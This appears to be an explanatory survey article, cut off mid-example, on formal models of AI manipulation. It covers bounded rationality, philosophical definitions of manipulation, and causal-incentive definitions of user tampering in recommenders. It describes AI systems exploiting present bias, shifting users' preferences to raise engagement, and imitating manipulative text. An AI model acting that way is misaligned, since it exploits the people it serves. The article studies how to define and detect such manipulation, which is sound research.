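# Formal models of AI manipulation as the exploitation of human bounded rationality

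## Background: imperfect reasoners and the parts of a formal model

Formal models of AI manipulation are mathematical descriptions of an AI system and a person it influences. Researchers use them to try to define exactly when the system benefits from the limits of that person's reasoning. The work comes mostly from computer science and economics, and its assumptions about people come from older research on how they make decisions.

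A video feed's recommender, the software that picks the next clip, might learn only from how many minutes people watch. A viewer decides over dinner to stop at eleven. At eleven she is tired, the next clip starts automatically, and she watches until midnight and regrets it in the morning. The extra hour still counts as a success for the recommender because it added to the minutes watched. This can happen without anyone at the company intending to break her resolution or even knowing about it, because the software tried many ways of choosing clips and kept the ones that held people longer.

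Such conflicts are common. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites the psychologists Reinecke and Hofmann, who found that more than half of all social media sessions clash with another important goal. *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) points to YouTube users who spoke of being "sucked down a rabbit hole" of videos that they themselves thought mediocre. But regret does not establish manipulation. A good novel also keeps people up past midnight, and few would call the novelist manipulative. To say whether and how the feed is different, we need an account of how the viewer reasons and where her reasoning fails.

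### Bounded rationality

The standard of comparison is the "economic man" of economic theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, this imaginary agent knows all the options, foresees the consequences of each, and can solve whatever optimisation problem the choice presents. Such an agent picks the option with the highest expected utility,

$$V = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i),$$

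where $p_i$ is the probability of outcome $x_i$ and $u(x_i)$ is how much the agent values it. Take a gamble with even chances of losing 10 euros and winning 20. If utility is simply money, it is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. Raise the chance of losing to two thirds and the value falls to zero.

In 1955 the American social scientist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, objected that there was no evidence that people perform such calculations in situations of any complexity. He wanted a theory of choice that fits the information and computing power people actually have, an idea he later named bounded rationality. His best-known proposal is satisficing, which means searching until an option is good enough and then stopping. For example, someone selling a house might set an acceptable price of $15,000 and take the first offer that beats it, without estimating the probabilities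 of later offers. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allow about 10²⁴ legal continuations, but that a player who searched only for clearly won positions could get by with examining fewer than a hundred.

Economists have often turned Simon's idea back into an optimisation problem, in which people maximise utility after accounting for the time and effort of thinking. Simon himself cared more about the procedure people follow. Most of the formulas below follow the economists, probably because their version is easier to write down. *More Than Irrational* (2025) is a recent example. Its simulated user navigates as well as possible with a decaying memory, and so takes routes that look foolish to an observer with perfect recall. An inference method needed fewer than 100 observed steps to recover how limited the memory was. The method was meant for building assistants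 that compensate for forgetting, but a system that exploited forgetting would need the same estimate.

Bounded rationality matters for manipulation because a system can learn to induce mistakes that recur in the same circumstances. Purely random mistakes are harder to exploit because they follow no pattern the system could learn.

### Four ways to write down an imperfect reasoner

The default human model in much AI research keeps the ideal agent and adds noise. Under logit choice, also called Boltzmann rationality, a person picks option $a$ with probability

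$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\rho u(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\rho u(b)}}.$$

The parameter $\rho$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. (Papers usually write it $\beta$, but $\beta$ has another meaning below.) If stopping at eleven is worth one unit more to the viewer than continuing to watch, she stops half the time with $\rho = 0$, about 73% of the time with $\rho = 1$, and over 99% of the time with $\rho = 5$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives this formula, known as logit choice, from satisficing. It fixes the person's average reward slightly below the maximum and assumes as little as possible about everything else.

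The noise has no pattern beyond the size of the stakes, so it cannot represent systematic errors. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that noisy rationality cannot cover all the ways in which people fail to act optimally. Around eleven o'clock, the viewer errs towards watching most nights, rather than at random. Software that assumed her errors were just noise would conclude that she likes late-night clips. *Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of error on artificial decision problems and a driving task. When the person was short-sighted but the software assumed noise, its inferences about what the person wanted were very poor. The inferences were much better when the software knew that the person was short-sighted, even if it got the details wrong.

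Short-sightedness has a standard formula of its own. Economists call it present bias, and *Temptation* (2024) gives the usual version:

$$U_t = u_t + \beta\left(\delta u_{t+1} + \delta^2 u_{t+2} + \dots\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the ordinary discount factor, which reduces the value of each later period by the same proportion, and $\beta$ below 1 further reduces the value of everything that is not happening now. Suppose the next clip gives the viewer 3 units of pleasure at once and 4 units of tiredness tomorrow, with $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 1$. At dinner both lie in the future, so the clip is worth 0.7 × (3 − 4) = −0.7 and she resolves to skip it. At eleven the pleasure is immediate and only the tiredness is discounted, so the same clip is worth 3 − 0.7 × 4 = 0.2 and she wants to watch it.

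The harm from present bias depends partly on whether people foresee it. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish naive people, who expect to keep their resolutions, from sophisticated people, who know they will not. Foresight helps with unpleasant tasks, which naive people put off again and again. But for a pleasant activity that a person does exactly once, they found that a tiny present bias can do serious harm only to sophisticated people. Someone who knows she will give in near the end sees less point in holding out just before then. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so she gives in far too early.

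Attention is a third place where people fall short, and here the usual treatment does not posit any mistake. In models of rational inattention, which go back to the economist Christopher Sims, a person maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u] - \lambda I,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information between the facts and the person's action, and $\lambda$ is the price of attention per bit, as *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal* (2022) sets it out. Mutual information measures how closely the action tracks the facts. A viewer who leaves autoplay on whatever the next clip may be has $I = 0$ and pays nothing. That can be her best choice if checking costs more than it would save. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) applies the same framework to people who search with an AI system's help. For manipulation the interesting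 quantity is $\lambda$, since a designer who buries the autoplay setting three menus deep has raised its price.

The last departure concerns beliefs, and it needs Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability when evidence arrives. The belief before the evidence is the prior and the belief after it is the posterior:

$$P(\text{state} \mid \text{signal}) = \frac{P(\text{signal} \mid \text{state})\,P(\text{state})}{P(\text{signal})}.$$

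A shopkeeper who sells through an online marketplace thinks an order has a 25% chance of being fraudulent. The marketplace attaches a warning to 90% of fraudulent orders and 10% of honest ones, and this order carries a warning. Out of 1,000 orders with the same initial chance of fraud, the marketplace would flag 225 fraudulent ones and 75 honest ones, so the posterior probability that this order is fraudulent is 225/300, or 75%.

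Real shopkeepers may not move that far. The fraud setting comes from Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, who model a person stuck part of the way between prior and posterior:

$$\text{belief} = (1-\alpha) \times \text{prior} + \alpha \times \text{Bayesian posterior}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.7$, the warning raises the shopkeeper's belief only to 0.3 × 25% + 0.7 × 75% = 60%. If he asks for extra verification once his belief reaches 60%, the warning is just enough. A weaker warning that would bring a perfect Bayesian to 65% would bring him only to 53%, so the Bayesian would ask for verification and he would not. This imperfection therefore makes a person harder to influence. A bias helps an influencer only if it favors the outcome the influencer wants or if the influencer can adjust to it.

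### Acting over time

None of these formulas yet contains an AI system. The usual model of one is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding, by trial and error, a policy that maximizes total reward over some number of steps, called the horizon. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) model news recommendation as an MDP in which the state records the user's recent clicks, an action is an item to show, and the reward counts clicks or likes.

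A toy feed with two actions shows how much the horizon matters. A stand-alone clip always gets 10 minutes of watching. The first episode of a long series gets only 6, but it puts the viewer into a new state, "following the series", in which every further episode gets 15.

| Horizon | Stand-alone clips throughout | Series throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 2 steps | 20 minutes | 21 minutes |
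| 3 steps | 30 minutes | 36 minutes |

A system that looks one step ahead shows the clip, while one that looks two steps ahead gives up four minutes now to change the viewer's state, because the changed viewer is worth more. Neither system contains the idea of hooking anyone. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions that a recommender might use long series to benefit from the sunk cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of the time already spent on it.

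Short horizons can also cause harm. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which wins a click today but loses the user's trust later. A short-horizon system promotes clickbait because it ignores that later loss, and avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### What a model has to supply

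The toy feed represents the viewer only as a transition between states. The table would be the same whether she loved the series, could not stop herself from watching, or was asleep while autoplay ran. A formal model of manipulation needs four parts: an objective for the influencer, a model of the human, a baseline, and a test that separates manipulation from other influence.

The objective is what the influencer gains, which in the opening case is minutes watched. It need not be selfish. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party host who sees a guest empty the bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. A platform that sincerely tries to make users happy can do the same harm if it infers their wishes from their behaviour. The objective is also not the only source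 of manipulative behaviour, since a language model can learn it by imitating manipulative text in its training data.

The human model specifies how a person forms beliefs, makes choices, and changes in response to the system's actions. It can include any of the four formulas above. It also determines which weaknesses the formal model can represent. For example, if it uses only logit choice, a viewer can break a resolution only through random error.

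Measuring influence requires a baseline. The person's earlier state is a poor one, because people change without anyone manipulating them, and many changes are improvements, as when a news feed leaves its reader better informed. Carroll and colleagues (2024) instead compare the system with a policy that does nothing, under which the person's preferences would have developed differently or stayed the same. This baseline can also be hard to determine, because it depends on what the person would have done otherwise. An hour on a feed late at night deprives a viewer of sleep if she would have gone to bed, but does her little harm if she would have opened a different app. Anwar and colleagues include such outside options in their model and conclude that it may be best to show nothing to a student who is avoiding exam preparation.

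The test for manipulation is the most contested part of a formal model. Philosophers have described manipulation as bypassing a person's reason, as trickery and as pressure, and none of these translates easily into mathematics. Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a counterfactual test for recommenders. A system is exploiting its power over users if the same learning process would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations had no effect on what users want. This test is exact, and it flags the series example. Outside the news feeds they designed it for, it would also flag a good language tutor, whose whole plan depends on changing the pupil. Distinguishing the tutor from a manipulative recommender takes a further criterion, perhaps secrecy or harm, and defining harm requires a rule about which of a person's conflicting wishes count as her interests.

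The models in the following sections differ mainly in which of the four parts they leave underdeveloped. Kasirzadeh and Evans give a precise test, but their simulated user does no reasoning, good or bad. It consists of three probabilities, for clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles, and a rule by which articles from the opposing side strengthen the user's existing leaning. Pan and colleagues specify how updating is flawed but give no test. Their mathematics is the same whether the marketplace is misleading the shopkeeper or giving him sound advice that he undervalues.

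Some models contain no explicit irrationality. The user in *Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) updates by Bayes' rule, has consistent preferences and leaves the platform as soon as staying is no longer worth it. Her only limit is how fast she can take in information. If the platform knows her preferences perfectly and has complete control over what she sees, maximising her attention still leaves her no better off than if she had never opened it. A definition of manipulation that required the person to make a mistake would not cover this case.

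## What philosophers and AI researchers mean by manipulation

Researchers who write a formal test for manipulation usually base it on philosophy, but philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by the philosopher Robert Noggle in March 2026) opens with an example in which Tonya plans to do one thing and Irving wants her to do another. Irving might charm her, exaggerate the advantages of his option, make her feel guilty, nag her, make her doubt her own judgement, or threaten to sulk. People call all of these tactics manipulation, although some mislead Tonya and others only make refusing unpleasant. A good definition would cover them all but exclude honest argument and threats at gunpoint.

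Most philosophers also want a definition that leaves open whether manipulation is wrong. An interrogator who plays on a terrorist's emotions to learn the location of a bomb seems both to manipulate her and to be justified in doing so. If "manipulation" meant wrongful influence, nobody could call an influence manipulation before deciding that it was wrong.

### Influence that gets around reason

One natural idea is that manipulation bypasses reason, influencing people without engaging their capacity to weigh reasons. This explains why manipulation seems opposed to rational persuasion, and it fits the popular (and probably false) picture of subliminal advertising, in which a message too brief to notice makes people buy a drink. But the idea, read literally, excludes everything on Irving's list, since Tonya can still deliberate while he nags her or makes her feel guilty. If bypassing reason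 instead covers any influence that is not rational, then manipulation includes showing people graphic images of what smoking does to the body, and even dressing up for a job interview.

In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) looked for a reading between these extremes and found a counterexample to each one he tried. His first example is a presidential candidate who has no religious faith but quotes Scripture to win religious voters. The candidate does not bypass their reasoning, because the trick works only if they infer from the quotations that he is like them.

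Gorin argues that manipulation does not require interfering with reasoning, as a manipulator might by making someone too frightened to think clearly. In one of Gorin's cases, a doctor does not want to spend scarce resources on a ninety-year-old patient. The doctor truthfully tells her that 10% of patients do not survive the treatment, instead of telling her that 90% do, and she turns it down. Without disrupting her thinking, he has used a flaw that was already there, the framing effect, which makes people respond differently to the same fact in different words. Of Gorin's cases, this one is closest to the subject of formal models, because the framing effect is a systematic departure from ideal choice.

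The doctor stops his patient's reasoning from serving her own aims, but manipulation may not require this. Suppose James will inherit money when his cousin Jacques dies, and Jacques believes that life is worth living only if God exists. James gives him the best available arguments for atheism, and Jacques, after careful reflection, kills himself. James seems to have manipulated Jacques, even though Jacques's reasoning served the aims and beliefs he had.

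Gorin's last examples suggest that people can be manipulated into doing what they have good reason to do. This counts against the reply that Jacques still had no good reason to die, and that manipulation leads people away from what they really have reason to do. In one example, a man plans to tell an outrageous lie in two months' time. He spends those months giving sound advice and good arguments to earn the listener's trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. The listener was right to follow the advice, yet the man seems to have been manipulating him all along. Gorin concludes that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is a good one, so they will use good reasons whenever those work best.

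Someone who thinks of manipulation as trickery can resist this conclusion, because the example depends on a concealed plan. They can say that the man was trying to produce trust he would not deserve. Other philosophers connect manipulation with reason without claiming that it bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2025 proposal by Massimo Renzo, on which a manipulator intentionally interferes with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, and uses their own reasoning to do it. It is hard to say which reasons count, because the reasons a person thinks she has may differ from those she would have if she knew all the facts, and both may differ from her moral reasons.

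### Trickery and pressure

The trickery account extends the idea of deception from beliefs to desires and emotions. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) describes these as three "levers" that a manipulator tries to move away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what the person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Suppose Jack and Jill are arguing about whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that her employer may be about to lay people off, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. What he says is true but irrelevant to the decision, so on this account he is manipulating her.

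This view has the advantage of not needing a list of forbidden techniques. Psychological conditioning is manipulative when it gives someone desires that go against her own judgement, but not when a therapist uses it to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgement.

Noggle considered defining the ideal settings by an objective standard, the target's own standard or the influencer's, and chose the influencer's. He drew an analogy with lying, since a liar asserts what he himself disbelieves, whether or not it is true. He also thought that people can obey a rule against manipulation only if they can tell when they are breaking it. He accepted that, by this standard, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone, although he may be doing something worse.

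This choice makes the account hard to apply to AI. The recommender that keeps a viewer up past eleven has no opinion about which desires would be ideal for her, so it cannot be trying to move her away from them. To call it manipulative on this account, a modeller would have to use one of the standards Noggle rejected, either the viewer's own or an objective one.

Gorin objects that the account misses paternalistic manipulation, in which the manipulator steers people towards what he thinks they have good reason to do. A more common objection is that it misses nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. A parent who gives in to nagging and buys a teenager a new phone may have no false beliefs or misplaced emotions and may just want the nagging to stop.

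The best evidence for treating manipulation as pressure comes from cases like one described by the bioethicists Faden, Beauchamp and King. A patient doubts that a drug is the best course but takes it anyway, because the doctor has made clear that he will be upset if the patient refuses. They placed manipulation between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which a person can hardly resist. A definition based on trickery leaves out the patient's case, but one based on pressure is also incomplete, because Iago manipulates Othello by deceiving him without pressuring him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore claim only that some manipulation works through it.

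A definition that counts either trickery or pressure as manipulation covers far more cases. In 1978 Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition does not explain what the two kinds have in common. In 2025 Noggle proposed that both induce mistakes. On his "Mistake Account", trickery produces a faulty mental state, while pressure produces akrasia, or acting against one's own better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the claim about akrasia may not convince everyone. The parent who buys the phone might reasonably judge that peace is worth the money, and so would not be acting against their better judgement.

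The account fits the late-night viewer well, but it depends on her judgment about whether she ought to stop, which the present-bias formula leaves out. At eleven the formula gives the next clip a positive value, so she watches. That value is the same whether she still thinks she ought to stop, and is therefore acting akratically, or has changed her mind and is not.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

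Accounts of manipulation through technology often treat secrecy as central. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert in this sense if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it.

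The strength of this view is that it distinguishes manipulation from arguments and threats, which only affect people who notice them. It also explains why people worry about platforms in particular, since users seldom know what the software has inferred about them.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, replies that manipulation is often done in plain view. He borrows one case in which an employee openly tempts a recovering alcoholic to drink because the two are competing for a promotion. In another, a marketing expert nearing thirty sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why the companies do it, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also thinks the hidden-influence view wrongly makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices the influence, rather than on what the manipulator does. If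 a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the view implies that no manipulation took place, even though the salesman did what he would have done to a less alert customer.

Klenk argues instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method of getting someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether it reveals to her any reasons she has for doing so. The manipulator would have chosen the method even if it revealed none. This definition covers open temptation and sound arguments chosen only for their effect. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk adds that trickery accounts mistake a side effect for the aim, because manipulators want a result and only incidentally make someone's beliefs or emotions faulty.

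The usual worry about this definition is that it is too broad. Parents often get small children to do things without showing them why, and designers who put healthy food at eye level may not care whether customers learn anything about nutrition. Klenk accepts that both are manipulating people, because he does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself. People who want the word to refer only to something objectionable will find this hard to accept.

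Defining manipulation as carelessness is especially attractive for AI because a system needs little in the way of a mind to meet the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones raise engagement. It may arrive at methods that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them deliberately. One could conclude that manipulation never needed intent, that the algorithm does not manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. On Klenk's view, the algorithm manipulates in the full sense, to the extent that nothing in its operation shows concern for users' reasons. A related view blames designers who took too little care to prevent this. Some philosophers had already loosened the intent requirement for humans. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only aim to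 get her way and be reckless about how she does it, and that she may not be aware of this aim.

Manipulation may have no single definition. In *An Elusive Concept* (2025), Shlomo Cohen argues that no good theory of manipulation can be built from persuasion, deception, coercion or any combination of them. He treats manipulation as a cluster concept, in which clear cases share many features but no set of features is both necessary and sufficient. If he is right, any yes-or-no mathematical test will misclassify some cases, and a score might fit the concept better.

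### Definitions written for AI

The definition in Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, follows the "either one" strategy. These DeepMind researchers call a language system's communication manipulative if a person registers something from the system and responds in a way that benefits it, for at least one of three reasons:

- the communication has bypassed the person's rational deliberation;
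- the person has adopted a faulty mental state;
- the person is under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

The benefit clause is the part of the definition that was designed for AI. It is often unclear what benefits a human manipulator, but engineers usually know a system's training objective and can check whether the person's response improved the system's score. The clause is meant to separate systematic manipulation, which the objective encourages, from error. The definition has no intent clause because it is hard to establish whether a language model intends anything.

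Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition is too broad, since it can include health warnings with frightening pictures, sad stories, and jokes that depend on a moment of false belief. They accept this because they would rather know about such behaviour than miss it. The definition is arguably too narrow in one respect. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on characterising manipulation, object that checking the objective misses what a model learned by imitation. A model that has only learned to predict text gains nothing from how a reader reacts. If it reproduces a guilt trip from a novel, the benefit clause seems to exclude this from counting as manipulation.

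Carroll and colleagues describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation can differ, but do not commit to one definition. Each axis has its own difficulties.

A system has an *incentive* to influence people if doing so increases its reward, or lowers its loss, during training. An incentive doesn't guarantee manipulation, since the system may never learn to act on it. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, because a system with random settings could behave manipulatively by chance.

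*Intent* is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. A system intends a behaviour if researchers can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. Researchers have tried to make this exact with causal definitions, but many require access to the system's model of the world, which cannot be inspected in a language model. However, a definition of manipulation without intent would include a harmful action that a system tried once while exploring at random.

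*Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Researchers cannot measure it just by asking people whether they are aware, because people may misunderstand the software and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues lean towards making covertness a requirement. They argue that people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they do not. Klenk would disagree. Someone who gives in to an obvious guilt trip has hardly accepted it, but "coercion" seems too strong a word.

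On one definition, an action harms a person if they would have been better off without it. A definition of manipulation that requires harm rules out beneficial manipulation, but one that doesn't may wrongly include tutoring, such as software that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition closest to the language of bounded rationality. Most of its authors are Google DeepMind researchers, and Susser and Kenton are co-authors. Under its definition, a manipulative output must meet three conditions. It must be likely to convince users to form, strengthen or change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. It must do this "by exploiting cognitive biases and heuristics or misrepresenting information", where heuristics are mental shortcuts. It must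 also be likely to undermine the user's cognitive autonomy or the quality or integrity of their decision-making. The last two conditions distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which also meets the first but works by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence.

The definition is based on what an output is likely to do, so evaluators can apply it to a text before anyone has acted on it, which they cannot do with Kenton and colleagues' definition. El-Sayed and colleagues' definition has no clause about benefit, intent, harmful results or covertness, although they discuss covertness and acknowledge Klenk's challenge to it. They also separate a harmful process from a harmful outcome. Sound advice to give a child a nutritious meal is still rational persuasion, even if the meal harms the child because of an allergy nobody knew about.

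Whether a speaker exploits a bias seems to depend on whether they chose their wording because of it. A doctor has to mention either survival or death first, and either choice may sway the patient, but that does not excuse every choice of wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an analogy with a man on a crowded train who is bound to bump into people and uses this as cover to push a rival for a job out of the door. For software, researchers could ask whether it would have chosen the same words for someone without the bias. A test that examines only the output cannot answer that question, and it would also fail to flag the sound advice of Gorin's would-be liar.

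### What a formal model would have to represent

Each criterion refers to something that a mathematical model would have to contain before anyone could test for it.

| Criterion | Quantity the model needs |
|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | The gap between the person's actual choice and the choice she would make by weighing her reasons properly |
| Faulty mental state (Noggle) | An ideal for her beliefs, desires and emotions, and her distance from it with and without the influence |
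| Pressure | The cost that the system attaches to refusing |
| Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Her beliefs about what the system is doing, compared with its actual policy |
| Exploited bias (El-Sayed and colleagues) | The size of the bias, such as β for present bias, and how the policy would change without it |
| Carelessness (Klenk) | How far the choice of message depends on whether it reveals her reasons, apart from its effect on what she does |
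| Benefit or incentive (Kenton and colleagues) | The reward that the system gains through her response |
| Intent (Carroll and colleagues) | The system's own predictions of its effect on her, and their role in its choice of action |
| Harm (Carroll and colleagues) | Her welfare with the influence and under the baseline |

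## Definitions by causal incentive and intent

Computer scientists have defined two of these criteria, incentive and intent, in exact causal terms. Engineers can often work out a system's incentives from how they built it, without looking inside it. The main tool for this is the causal influence diagram. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) develops it from older diagrams meant to help people make decisions, and uses it to predict what a system will do if its training rewards it for a given objective.

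### Drawing a recommender

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Decision nodes, drawn as squares, stand for the system's choices. Utility nodes, drawn as diamonds, stand for its rewards, and structure nodes, drawn as circles, stand for the other relevant variables. An arrow into a structure or utility node means the first variable affects the second. An arrow into a decision node means the system knows the first variable's value when it chooses.

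Kasirzadeh and Evans diagram a news feed in two stages. In the simple version, $S_1$ is the record of a user's recent clicks, $A_1$ is a recommendation and $R_1$ is a reward. The system sees $S_1$ before choosing $A_1$. $S_1$ and $A_1$ both affect the updated record $S_2$, and the reward depends on how the record changed. This pattern repeats at every later step.

This version leaves out users' reasons for clicking. For example, two students, Alice and Bob, have just joined a platform, and each has clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Because their click records are identical, the simple diagram gives them the same chance of clicking on an article about federal politics, although Alice is more likely to do so.

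Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add a hidden variable, $\theta$, for the interests that the click record does not capture. An arrow runs from $\theta_1$ to $S_2$, because interests affect clicks, and another from $A_1$ to $\theta_2$, because what people read can change their interests. The system now has two kinds of route to reward:

$$A_1 \to S_2 \to R_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_1 \to \theta_2 \to S_3 \to R_2.$$

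The system can get a click by recommending something the user already wants to read, or by first changing what the user wants. Kasirzadeh and Evans regard the first route as intended and safe, and the second as the source of the danger.

### The control incentive

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable $X$. In words, the system has one if its influence on $X$ makes a difference to its expected reward. In symbols, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$ and some possible decision $d$,

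$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid o],$$

where $U$ is total reward and $o$ is what the system observes before deciding. The term $U_{X_d}$ is the reward the system would get if $X$ took the value it would have had after decision $d$, while everything else followed from the decision actually made. The comparison isolates the part of the reward that passes through $X$.

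Suppose a feed can show an inflammatory political headline, which makes readers angry, or a recipe, which leaves them calm. Angry readers click on the headline 60% of the time and calm readers 30%, while 40% of readers click on the recipe whatever their mood. The best choice is the headline, with a 60% click rate. If the feed showed the headline but readers stayed as calm as the recipe would have left them, the click rate would fall to 30%, so the feed has a control incentive on readers' mood. If calm readers also clicked on the headline 60% of the time, the feed would still make people angry but would gain nothing from their anger, and the definition deliberately excludes such side effects.

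Everitt and colleagues prove that an incentive on $X$ is possible only if the diagram has a directed path from the decision to a reward through $X$, and that if such a path exists, some set of numbers would create an incentive. An engineer can therefore use the diagram alone to rule an incentive out, but needs the numbers to establish one. The diagram also doesn't show which of two incentives is stronger. The proof covers diagrams with a single decision, though the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision.

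### Two definitions of user tampering

In the news-feed diagram, a path runs from recommendations through the user's interests, $\theta$, to later rewards, so a control incentive on $\theta$ is possible. Kasirzadeh and Evans use this to define user tampering in two ways.

Tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental goal to affect the user's interests at some step. This requires both a control incentive on those interests and a way of changing them that raises expected reward. A system *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state $s$,

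$$\pi(s) \neq \pi'(s),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy it learned and $\pi'$ is the one the same learning process would have produced if recommendations could not affect later interests. This is the counterfactual test described earlier.

The toy feed with the long series shows the difference between learnable and exploited tampering. If the system looks only one step ahead, none of the rewards it counts come after the change in the viewer, so tampering is not learnable. If it looks two steps ahead, tampering is learnable, because starting the series earns 21 minutes instead of 20. But if training stopped before the system discovered that viewers stay with a series, it would keep showing stand-alone clips, and tampering would be learnable but not exploited.

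The second definition is too broad because it counts any difference between the two policies as exploitation, even one that benefits the user. For example, clickbait loses users' trust, so a far-sighted system learns to avoid it. If recommendations could not affect trust, the system would learn to show clickbait instead. The two policies differ, so if trust is part of $\theta$, the system that avoids clickbait counts as exploiting its users. The test is also hard to run outside a simulation, such as the one Kasirzadeh and Evans built, because nobody can retrain a deployed feed on people whom it cannot influence.

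### Why remedies for reward tampering do not transfer

User tampering can look like a case of reward tampering, a better-known problem in which a system interferes with the way its reward is calculated. A robot might alter the settings that score its work, for example. The user can seem to be part of the scoring mechanism because the user's clicks decide whether a recommendation earns a reward.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this is a mistake. The feed's reward function is a fixed rule, such as one point per click, and the system never alters it. The user is part of the environment, and her interests help determine which state follows a recommendation. In Markov decision process terms, the system tampers with the transitions.

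The distinction matters because several remedies for reward tampering assume that the hidden quantity the system might interfere with does not affect the next state. To satisfy that assumption in a recommendation feed, a designer would have to delete the causal arrow from the user's interests to her clicks. This would require removing every measure of past success from the state, and the system then could not learn which recommendations work.

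One remedy that could in principle carry over is to build a model of the user's preferences and reward the system for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks that occur. Everitt and colleagues proposed this for recommenders, and it removes the path, since changing the real user no longer increases the reward. But if a user became interested in politics through a friend, a feed tied to the old model would keep showing her too little of it. Updating the model from her behaviour would let the feed influence its reward again, unless the designers could tell which changes the feed had caused.

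### From incentive to intention

Unlike a definition of incentive, a definition of intent has to require that the prospect of some outcome explains why the system chose as it did.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, define intention for any agent with beliefs about cause and effect and a utility for each outcome. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. In their example, Louis plants a bomb at a lunch table where Sibella is eating with Rufus, who stands between Louis and an inheritance. Louis would not plant the bomb if it had no effect on whether Rufus died, but he would still plant it if it had no effect on Sibella. He therefore intends Rufus's death but not Sibella's.

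The rough version fails if Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and either death would be reason enough to plant the bomb. He would then plant it even if either one were going to die anyway, so he would seem to intend neither death. Under the full definition, he intends the smallest set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, would make some alternative action at least as good. Here that set contains both deaths, so he intends both.

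Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine this idea and apply it to a recommender. A system with policy $\pi$ intentionally causes an outcome $Y$ if there is an alternative policy $\hat\pi$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[U \text{ with } Y \text{ fixed as it would be under } \pi],$$

and no smaller set of outcomes or circumstances would do.

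Their recommender can show comedy, drama or addictive content. Half its users prefer comedy and half prefer drama, and the system has access to each user's preference. Users watch anything that matches their preference and anything addictive. The system receives a reward of 1 when the user watches and 0 otherwise. A helpful policy that always matches the user's preference and a manipulative policy that always shows addictive content both earn the maximum reward of 1.

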